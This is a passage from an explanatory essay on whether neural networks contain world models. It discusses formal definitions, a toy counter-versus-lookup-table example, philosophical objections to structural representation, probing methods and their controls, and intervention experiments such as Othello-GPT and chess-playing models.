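A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can get it from the output. Had Radford's team trained the network to label reviews as positive or negative, finding sentiment inside would have been no surprise. They trained it to predict characters, and the next character by itself says almost nothing about sentiment. (Other researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

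None of this yet connects the model to what the later layers do. Li and colleagues call a world model *causally complete* if some function $\varphi_2$ gives the network's whole output from $M$ alone:

$$\varphi_2(g(z)) = f_2(z).$$

Li and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a complete world model in ChatGPT, though small networks trained on arithmetic problems may have one. The sentiment neuron certainly isn't complete, because knowing that a reviewer is pleased doesn't tell you the next letter. For partial models like this, they use a function $h$ to extract one aspect of the output, $A$, and require only that $\varphi_2(g(z)) = h(f_2(z))$. The aspect has to vary, or the condition would be trivial. For the sentiment neuron, $A$ is the sentiment of the text the network goes on to write, as judged by people. When Radford's team held the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and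 when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. A later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, but Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear.

These equations can also hold for the wrong reason. In the earlier case, the later layers ignore a faithful copy and use another part of the network. The two agree on every real input, so the output can be calculated from either. To find out which one the later layers use, an experimenter has to change one and leave the other alone, which produces activations that no input would. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the equation on such activations too.

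Finally, a world model is *local* if the conditions hold only for some part of the world. A neuron that tracks how reviewers feel may not track anything in particular in a legal contract. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose network.

### A token on five squares

A small example shows how much each condition matters. A token starts on square 3 of a row of squares numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. Each move is left, right or stay, and a move into a wall leaves the token where it is. After ten moves, a program has to report which direction, if any, is blocked: left on square 1, right on square 5, and neither on squares 2, 3 and 4.

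There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible histories of ten moves. One program is a table with a row for each history and the correct answer beside it. The other is a counter that stores one number $s$, starts it at 3, and updates it after every move by

$$s \leftarrow \min(5, \max(1, s + m)),$$

where $m$ is −1 for left, 0 for stay and 1 for right. Both programs are always correct. Let $M$ be the square the token is on.

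| Condition | Counter with five states | Table of 59,049 histories |
|---|---|---|
| Some linear $g$ gives the square | Yes | Yes |
| $g$ also works on histories not used to fit it | Yes | No |
| Learned | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent | Yes | Yes |
| Causally complete | Yes | Yes |
| Can start from a given square with no history | Yes | No |

The table does much better than it should. Its internal state is the row it has looked up, which we can write as a list of 59,049 numbers, with a 1 for that row and a 0 for every other row. A linear function multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If each row's weight is the number of the square where that row's history ends, the function always returns the right square.

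The square also counts as learned, because no linear function of the input gives it. In a weighted sum of the moves, a left as the tenth move would always make the same difference, but here it shifts the token by one if the token is on square 3 and not at all if it is on square 1. The square is emergent because the answer "neither" doesn't distinguish squares 2, 3 and 4. It is causally complete because it determines the answer, and switching the program to another row that ends on the same square doesn't change the answer.

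A probe fitted to the table does not generalise. Suppose a researcher fits $g$ on half the histories and tests it on the other half. The weights for the new rows have never been set, so the probe does no better than chance. Almost equal numbers of histories end on each square (11,770 on each end square and 11,859 on the middle one), so it will be right about one time in five. For the counter, a linear $g$ fitted to any two histories that end on different squares works for all the others.

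Li and colleagues suggest a related check, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's work on probes, which replaces the early layers with a random function and tests whether a probe can still recover the model. A linear probe works equally well after the rows of the table are shuffled, but the square can't be recovered if histories are assigned at random to the counter's five values. Li and colleagues clearly intend their definition to exclude lookup tables, and with a check like this it does. But excluding them depends entirely on the limits placed on $g$, and requiring $g$ to be linear is not much of a limit when there are as many activations as cases.

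### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman stated the general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know the structure of the outside world but not what it is like in itself. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, so on Russell's view we could know only how many things there are. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises the same worry about networks.

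A structural correspondence needs a relation $V$ among internal states, a relation $H$ among things in the world, and a mapping $c$ from the first to the second such that

$$V(v_i, v_j) \text{ holds exactly when } H(c(v_i), c(v_j)) \text{ holds.}$$

Someone could assign each of five coins to its own square in the token's row, in any order, and call two coins "neighbours" if their squares are next to each other. The coins would then correspond structurally to the row, but they wouldn't help anyone find out where the token is.

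The set-up in Li and colleagues' definition removes part of this freedom, because running the network determines which activations go with which state of the world, so a researcher can't choose. Limits on $g$ and $\varphi_1$ remove more, since the coins' "neighbour" relation exists only in a made-up list. The remaining case is a simple correspondence that exists but that the network doesn't use.

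The philosopher Nicholas Shea dealt with that case in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). He argued that an isomorphism, a structural correspondence that pairs things one to one, can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. For that, later processing must respond to the relation among the system's internal states, and the matching relation in the world must bear on whether the system succeeds. Williams calls these requirements causal sensitivity and success relevance.

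Williams uses Shea's example of a correspondence that fails the first requirement. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and under some mapping those colours will match something in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron. Place cells in rats plausibly meet both requirements. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain activates these cells while the rat is not moving and uses the connections among them to find the shortest way to a goal.

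Together, simplicity and use exclude the coins and the coloured neurons, which are most of what made Newman's objection worrying, but they don't determine what a structure is a model *of*. The token counter would work equally well for a lift in a five-storey building, with an equally simple mapping. We say that it models the token because its answers are right when $s$ matches the token's square, and the lift has nothing to do with them. The description of the program's insides therefore has to be supplemented with facts about its task and how it is connected to its surroundings.

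People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a structure in a language model that mirrors colours might be there because it mirrors the statistics of colour words. Both correspondences could be simple, and the network could be using either. Williams proposes testing cases where the two differ. For instance, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital. An experimenter could shift the network's activations towards the real relation between countries and capitals, or towards the pattern of word use, and see which change improves performance more.

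That requires a standard of performance. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków tonight, a network that still answered "Warsaw" tomorrow would be wrong about Poland but right about what people usually write. Williams takes the standard from training. Training on next-token prediction rewards probable text, whether or not it is true, while later training on human ratings favours answers partly because they are true. But a network trained only to predict might use the real capitals as an intermediate step, for instance when imitating someone who is bad at geography. An experimenter can use the standard to decide what to measure, but still has to find out which structure the network relies on.

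### How much use is enough?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns the philosophers' requirements into three testable conditions. First, the activations must carry information about a property, which a probe shows by predicting the property on inputs it wasn't fitted to. Second, the network must use that information, so an intervention that removes only that information should make the network perform worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so Harding asks that the intervention make every plausible successful probe less certain. Third, the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. For example, a network that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical may have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

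If the counter misrepresents the token's position, that single wrong value can explain both a mistake and the recovery from it. Suppose a fault leaves $s$ at 4 while the token is on square 3. If the token moves right, the program will wrongly report that right is blocked. If the token moves right again, both the token and $s$ will be at 5, and the error will disappear. By contrast, a misprint in the table, as with tic-tac-toe, affects only its own row.

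*Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes the findings less general. The definition may not need the condition, but researchers can still look for a pattern of connected errors, which is good evidence for an internal state.

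The requirement that a system use the structure inside it may also be too easy to meet. Some crickets have a cell that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, considers a simplified version of the cell that is either on or off. Its two states correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, and the difference in firing rate between them corresponds to the difference in frequency. The cricket escapes because this correspondence holds. So on a loose reading of "use", a simple detector has a structural representation, which most philosophers who defend the idea did not intend.

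One stricter reading requires the system to use the relations among its states as well as the states themselves. A traveller with a map of Europe, for example, uses the distance between the dots for Paris and Berlin as well as the dots. Artiga also discusses requiring sensitivity to those relations, a richer structure, or use when the thing represented isn't there to be detected. He doubts that any version gives defenders everything they want, because the added requirement alone may provide the whole explanation.

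A camera could watch the token on the five squares and light one of five lamps, one for each square. Lamp 1 is wired to a sign that reads "left blocked" and lamp 5 to one that reads "right blocked". The signs depend on the lamps, but nothing in the device depends on lamp 3 being next to lamp 4. The counter does depend on such a relation, because a move right takes it from each value to the next one up. Both devices have a world model if we require only a used correspondence with the current state, but the lamp device doesn't if we require used relations.

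### From tracking a state to knowing why

The weakest claim that deserves the name "world model" is that the network tracks the state, and the lamps satisfy it. A stronger claim is that the network represents transitions, meaning that some part of it takes square 3 and a move right as inputs and produces square 4.

Observing the states can't establish this. Compare the counter with a program that recounts the whole history from the first move each time. In both, a probe will find the correct square after every move, so the squares follow one another as the rules require. An experimenter has to change the internal state to tell the programs apart. Suppose the token is on square 4, and the experimenter sets the internal state to 2, then enters a move right. The counter goes to 3. The edit doesn't affect the recounting program, which goes to 5. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World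 Modeling in Transformers*, ran a test of this kind on a network trained on taxi routes, and they distinguish having a faithful map from reliably finding one's place on it.

Transitions alone are not enough for simulation, because the counter moves only when the token does. To simulate, a program must start from the current square, apply moves that nobody has made, and keep the imagined squares separate from the real one. It could then work out that the quickest way from square 2 to the right-hand wall takes three moves. This is close to what LeCun means by a world model, and to what the rats do in the route-planning models.

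A simulator may also handle a change to the world itself, like the heavier Sun in Andreas's example. Suppose someone adds a sixth square on the right. A program that stores its transitions as a list of 15 cases (five squares and three moves) needs one case corrected and three added. The counter's formula only needs its 5 changed to a 6. Both programs had the same transitions on the original row, but only the formula has a part that corresponds to the wall's position.

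Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a perfect simulator might not understand what it simulates. They begin with Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which spring back up after falling and so can carry signals. To test whether a number is prime, someone sets up that many dominoes in an input row. A signal runs down one stretch of dominoes if the machine finds a divisor, and down another if it finds none. With 641 dominoes in the input row, the divisor stretch stays standing. Someone who tracks every domino can say that each one in that stretch stood because its neighbours never hit it. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any particular domino.

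One could add "the number is prime" to the list of states. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this would answer the objection, but they think it would make the idea of a world model less informative and harder to refute. It doesn't seem to me that it has to. In Li and colleagues' definition, $M$ can be any description of the world that a person can understand, including whether the number of dominoes in a row is prime. An experimenter could look for that description in a network that predicts the dominoes, edit it, and find that the network doesn't use it.

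Gupta and Pruthi's examples from mathematics and physics are harder to fit into a world model. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can check each step and still struggle to see why the proof works. A simulator could likewise move correctly from one line to the next without representing why each step was chosen, because that reason is not part of the state that the step changes. The physics example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Karl Popper held that people who can picture the jumps don't understand the theory unless they know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that having a world model isn't the same as understanding a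 proof or a theory, but they don't conclude that AI systems can't understand such things.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets a lower standard than Popper's. It distinguishes grasping concepts, grasping the state of the world and grasping principles. A network grasps a principle when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. Replacing 59,049 rows with one line of arithmetic is a very small case of this, though it fails Popper's standard because nothing in the counter represents the question it was built to answer. An experimenter can look for the compact circuit with probes and interventions, but it is much less clear what activations would show that a network represents why Bohr needed the jumps.

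## What does it show that a probe can read facts about the world from a network?

Researchers who want to know whether a language model contains a map of the world usually start with a probe. They feed the network place names, save its activations, and look for a simple function that calculates each place's latitude and longitude from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, distinguishes questions about a network's structure from questions about its decisions. A probe gives evidence about structure, so even a successful one doesn't show how the latitude got into the activations or whether later layers use it.

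### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose a network computes a list of $d$ activations, $a_i$, when it processes the name of place $i$, and $y_i$ is the place's latitude. A linear probe predicts the latitude with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

$$\hat{y}_i = w \cdot a_i + b.$$

To find the weights, researchers commonly use ridge regression, which takes $n$ places and minimises

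$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term adds up the squared misses. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher picks its strength, $\lambda$, by cross-validation. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

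The probe is itself a fitted curve, usually with thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can fit perfectly just because it has enough parameters, like the degree-nine polynomial through ten points. Suppose $d$ is 1,600 and the researcher has 1,000 places, with every latitude replaced by a random number. With $\lambda = 0$, fitting the probe means solving 1,000 equations in 1,600 unknown weights. Unless some places' activations are exact combinations of others', infinitely many sets of weights solve all the equations, so the probe reproduces the random numbers exactly and scores 1 on those places. If the activations are random too, and the researcher picks the smallest weights that work, the probe will score about −1.7 on new places.

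A probe overfits most when its input has as many dimensions as there are training examples. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that read years from word vectors. At that point, the error on the training examples vanished and the error on held-out years peaked. A probe's success is therefore evidence about the network only when it is measured on held-out items.

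### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They collected 39,585 names of places around the world, and further sets for the United States and New York City. They also collected historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and dated newspaper headlines. They ran each name through the network, saved the activations at its last token, and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. These are some of the scores on held-out names, from a layer 60 percent of the way through the network:

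| Names | 7 billion parameters, linear probe | 70 billion, linear probe | 70 billion, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, scored little better than the linear ones, so most of the information they could find was already in linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model of how anything changes.

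They also raised the possibility that the network might represent only which country a place is in, with one direction in its activations for France, another for Japan and so on. A probe could multiply each of these by the country's latitude and put every place at the centre of its country. The network would then have the country labels, but their geographic arrangement would be only in the probe's weights.

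To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country's places left out, then used them to predict where those places are. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location than it did, so chance gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average score was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it didn't. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the average location but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude.

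Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well country labels alone predict a place's position. A predictor that is given only each place's true country, and predicts the average position of that country's training places, scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The smallest Llama-2 scored 0.88 on both, so its high score doesn't require a map. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

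The activations do seem to carry finer information than country labels, though. Barenholtz subtracted from them everything that country membership could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's score for the whole world was close to zero, but within countries the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

### Cups, tables and an invented city

Llama-2's training text mentions famous places many times, so later researchers tested positions that a network couldn't have learned from repeated mentions. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. That isn't very informative by itself, because the relation is a word in the sentence and a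 word count would find it too.

If the network places objects in something like ordinary space, then adding its directions for "above" and "right" should give its direction for "diagonally above and right". Such sums missed by an average of 67 degrees in the full space of activations, but by only 6 degrees in the three dimensions that best captured the differences between the spatial relations. So the network has a small, orderly subspace for these relations, but most of what distinguishes one sentence's activations from another's lies outside it. Adding the directions to the activations changed the network's answers as intended in 74 percent of trials, but in only 5 percent for "behind".

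Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a city 100 kilometres square and scattered 1,024 places over it, named with arbitrary identifiers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and direction from one place to another, and never gave it coordinates. Then they fitted a nonlinear probe to 90 percent of the places and tested it on the rest, where it missed by 1.2 kilometres on average. The same kind of probe on the model before this training missed by 39 kilometres, about the same as always guessing the centre of the city.

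This is stronger evidence than the Llama-2 results that training on text can produce a map. The names had no prior associations, and the sentences paired places regardless of how far apart they were, so counting which names occur together wouldn't locate the places. But the network had to combine thousands of explicit measurements, which ordinary text rarely contains, and the training destroyed its general language ability. So the experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose language model has such a map of the real world.

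### How much can the probe memorise?

Held-out tests are weaker when the test items share parts with the training items. Suppose a probe labels the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. Most words in the test sentences also occurred in the training sentences, so the probe can do well by memorising each word's usual label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn from the same 45 parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Since these labels follow no pattern, a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined

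$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2 percent of the real labels right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore have come from extra capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point.

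Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was lower on the first, at 26.0 compared with 31.4. The higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that a probe can tell individual words apart more easily there.

Other researchers have questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to the control is pure memorisation, because each word has one fixed label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts got 74.5 percent of the random labels right, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the word,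 and the random label depends only on the word, so success on the control doesn't come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This score penalises complicated probes, much as Akaike's trade-off penalises complicated models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as leaving the matter open. The caution about low selectivity seems right, but high selectivity doesn't show where the information came from. Testing on held-out place names already rules out plain memorisation, since the probe can't predict a random coordinate for a name it has never seen, but the probe could still memorise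 where each country is.

### Maps made of word counts

Places in the same country share a language, a currency and neighbours, so their names turn up among similar words. Barenholtz used static word vectors to test how much of the Llama-2 result this could explain. A static word vector is a compressed record of which words occur near a given word, and it stays the same wherever that word appears. Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name.

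On Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, the averages scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The words that contribute to these scores are sometimes easy to recognise. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west had vectors closer to those of words for American universities.

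Averaging can't separate two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles. For the places that had one, these vectors achieved an $R^2$ of 0.79 for both coordinates. Pythia-2.8B, an older language model, scored 0.77 and 0.81, and the smallest Llama-2 scored 0.89 and 0.90. For year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80, ahead of Pythia's 0.74 and close to Llama-2's 0.82. But precision on places differed more than the $R^2$ scores suggest, with a median error of 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors, 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2. The article vectors also had an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz supplied the right article, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to.

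Another baseline probes the vectors that enter the network's first layer. Probes on Llama-2's input vectors, averaged over each name's tokens, scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so later layers added a good deal. They may have added richer associations, a map, or both.

Karkada and colleagues explain why word counts contain maps at all. Suppose that the tendency of two months to appear near each other depends only on how many months apart they are. A table of these tendencies then looks the same if we shift every month by one, and the patterns that account for most of it are waves. If we compress the table to two dimensions, month $m$ gets the coordinates

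$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

up to scale, which puts the months on a circle in calendar order. For years and places, the tendency falls off with distance in time or space. The resulting waves let a linear probe recover a date or a latitude, just as adding enough waves together approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors and in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, and reports the same pattern for objects in the night sky in a field guide of 131,000 tokens and, more sharply, in the activations of a model with 123 billion parameters.

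Karkada and colleagues also deleted all the counts of two months occurring together. The circle survived because words such as "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too and still linked the months. This makes it hard to treat word counts and the world as rival explanations. The counts have this shape because people live through seasons and write about them, so a circle of months that comes from word counts still corresponds to the calendar. But a readable map isn't enough evidence that a model has anything beyond associations. Barenholtz, who doesn't claim that language models lack world models, suggests testing cases in which a place's described location conflicts with its name, such as a fictional town with a French name in a story set in Japan.

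### Reading a pendulum's speed

The same problem arises when a network's input is a series of measurements. Suppose someone records the angle of a swinging pendulum ten times a second and trains a network to predict the next angle. The pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, but the network receives only the angles. The difference between two successive angles gives the approximate speed, so a linear probe could calculate it directly from the input. If a linear probe can read the speed from the network's activations, that does not by itself show that the network has discovered a hidden part of the world.

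Floris Takens proved a much more general result, which Li and colleagues use as a warning. If $n$ numbers describe a system's state and a smooth rule changes them from one step to the next, then under mild conditions $2n + 1$ successive measurements of a single quantity determine the whole state. For the pendulum, where $n$ is 2, five angles are enough. The set of all such measurement sequences is a smoothly deformed copy of the set of states, so finding a copy inside the network may show only that the network has preserved information that was already in its input.

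To test whether the world model is *learned*, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to windows of the raw input. If the probe fails there but succeeds on the activations, the network has made the information easier to read. By Takens's theorem, a window can contain a copy of the system's state, but that copy may be too curved for a linear probe to read, and the early layers may have straightened it. A researcher looking for velocity or force in a network trained on orbits needs both this comparison and one with random early layers.

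### A grid the network holds but doesn't use

A structure can pass all these controls and still play no part in the network's answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if an experimenter can decode it but it does not affect the response. They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and gave language models the list of words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring cells. As the walk went on, distances between the words' activations came to match distances between their cells on the grid.

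Four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, could then continue the walk with a valid next word, as long as the walk was at the start of their own reply. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to answer a moment later, they did much worse, although the grid was just as visible in their activations. Even when they succeeded, they may not have used the grid. Any word that followed "city" earlier in the walk could validly follow it again, so copying would have worked.

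A harder task required the model to use the grid. After the walk, the researchers gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy reached only about 40 percent. When the researchers listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models got more than 75 percent right, so those models could learn the rule. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

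Part of the explanation is that the activations for the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than they had during the walk. So a probe that finds a grid at one point in a text doesn't show that the network has it available at another.

Xia and colleagues' results for an invented city raise a similar doubt. After they also trained their network on shortest routes, a probe could read its current position at each step to within about 3 kilometres. But when they replaced one step of a route with a different road, the network chose the next road correctly only 12 percent of the time. They had probed ordinary routes, so the internal position may itself have been wrong after the detour. Gurnee and Tegmark tested more directly, on a small scale, whether a model uses what a probe can read. They fixed the value of one neuron in Llama-2, which shifted the decade the model gave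 for a song, a film and a book.

### A regularity between activations and places

How much a successful probe shows depends on which places the researcher held out of its training data. Holding out a random sample tests the probe on more data from the same source, which can show a good fit. Holding out a whole country, or every lake or building, tests whether the probe generalizes to a region or type of place it wasn't trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes got noticeably worse on unseen countries but only slightly worse on most unseen types of place, so for Llama-2 the relation between activations and locations holds beyond the places used to train the probe.

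A probing result alone is therefore at best a phenomenological law relating a network's activations to facts about the world. It isn't a mechanistic model of the network because we can't use it to predict what changing the activations would do, just as we can't use the link between barometers and storms to predict what moving a barometer's needle would do. The result supports the claim that something inside the network corresponds to the state of the world, but not that the network uses it.

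### When a probe fails

A probe's failure is even harder to interpret than its success, because the network may lack the information or may hold it at another layer, at another token, or in a form the probe can't read. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes dated headlines more accurately when they read the activations at a full stop added after the headline rather than at its last word. Putting ten random tokens before a name made their probes noticeably worse. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models contain only "limited" geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that result to the size of the models, none of which had more than 345 million parameters.

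The shape of the probe matters too. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, probes did worse than guessing the average position for every representation, and the median error in longitude for the Americas was over 140 degrees. That looks like strong evidence against a map. But suppose a network represented places on the equator as points on a perfect circle, and we fitted a linear probe for longitude using only the half from 0° to 180° east. The best fit would be

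$$\text{predicted longitude} = 90^\circ - 73^\circ \times \cos(\text{true longitude}).$$

The probe would predict 71° east for a place at 75° west, an error of 146 degrees. It would fail even though the network's map was flawless, because longitude on a circle isn't a linear function of position.

A failed probe is more informative when the same kind of probe succeeds in a closely matched case. Xia and colleagues' probe found the coordinates of their invented city after training but not before, using the same places and number of examples. This is good evidence that the original model had no coordinates for those names, at least in any form such a probe could learn to read from about 900 places.

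## What does it show that editing an internal state changes the output?

When pharmacologists blocked the sodium current in a nerve fibre, the fibre stopped firing, which showed that the impulse depends on sodium. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by stopping the computation at some layer, changing some of the activations, and letting the remaining layers run on the altered values. If a probe has found a representation of a game board in the activations, they can change a piece on that board and see whether the network's next move changes to match the edited board. Such an edit is an intervention in Woodward's sense only if it affects the output solely through the represented board, which is hard to guarantee.

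### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (four discs are on the board from the start). Nothing in the tokens showed that C4 is next to B4. They trained one copy on games from a set of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Before training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 93.29 percent of the time. After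 training, the rate was 5.17 percent for the championship copy and 0.01 percent for the random-game copy.

To check that the network hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This copy had an error rate of 0.02 percent on test games that weren't in its training data.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27 percent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2 percent at the same layer of the untrained network.

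To edit the board, they reversed the way a probe learns. They held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations $x$, in small steps, until it reported the board they wanted:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between the probe's report and the wanted board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Changing one layer wasn't enough. In an example they give, the next layer restored the original disc, since it also draws on activations from earlier moves that the edit hadn't touched. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later compared the activations to scratch paper on which several layers write and read. They note that editing a single layer still had some effect.

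If the altered board allowed $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 boards that a legal game could reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most about 60 of the 1,000 boards can have had any.

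On another 1,000 boards, none of which a legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game passed through these boards, so a store of moves for familiar positions could not have helped. The later layers seem to work out legal moves from whatever the squares contain.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because the researchers had them look for the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on 99.6 percent of squares, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never got past about 75 percent. A direction that means "mine" stands for black on black's turns and white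 on white's, so a probe for colour would have to reverse its reading of that direction on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. The network did have a good model of the board, but the earlier account was wrong about its form.

With the right categories, the internal state could be edited by addition alone. To make a square "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 per board to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The method of small steps had done about equally well, but it computed a new change for every position. Using a fixed direction for each square tests a more specific claim about the network, which could easily have turned out to be false.

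The edits don't show that every move depends on the board. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct set of legal moves from a layer before the first one where the whole board was correct. Yet editing the board in such positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. They suspect that the network uses the board together with simpler rules that need only part of it.

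Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned similar features for the board. This makes the original Othello result less likely to be a quirk of one network, though the new evidence comes from reading boards rather than editing them. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines networks trained on a mixture of Othello and games with altered rules. Directions fitted to boards from ordinary Othello could edit boards from a variant nearly as well as directions fitted to that variant, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researcher has found the exact direction the network uses.

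### Chess, mazes and taxis

The early Othello edits worked on the network trained on random games but not on the one trained on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the second network had been trained on too few games. He trained a network of 50 million parameters on 16 million chess games from the internet, written as strings of characters. It played legal moves 99.8 percent of the time, and linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for probes on an untrained network.

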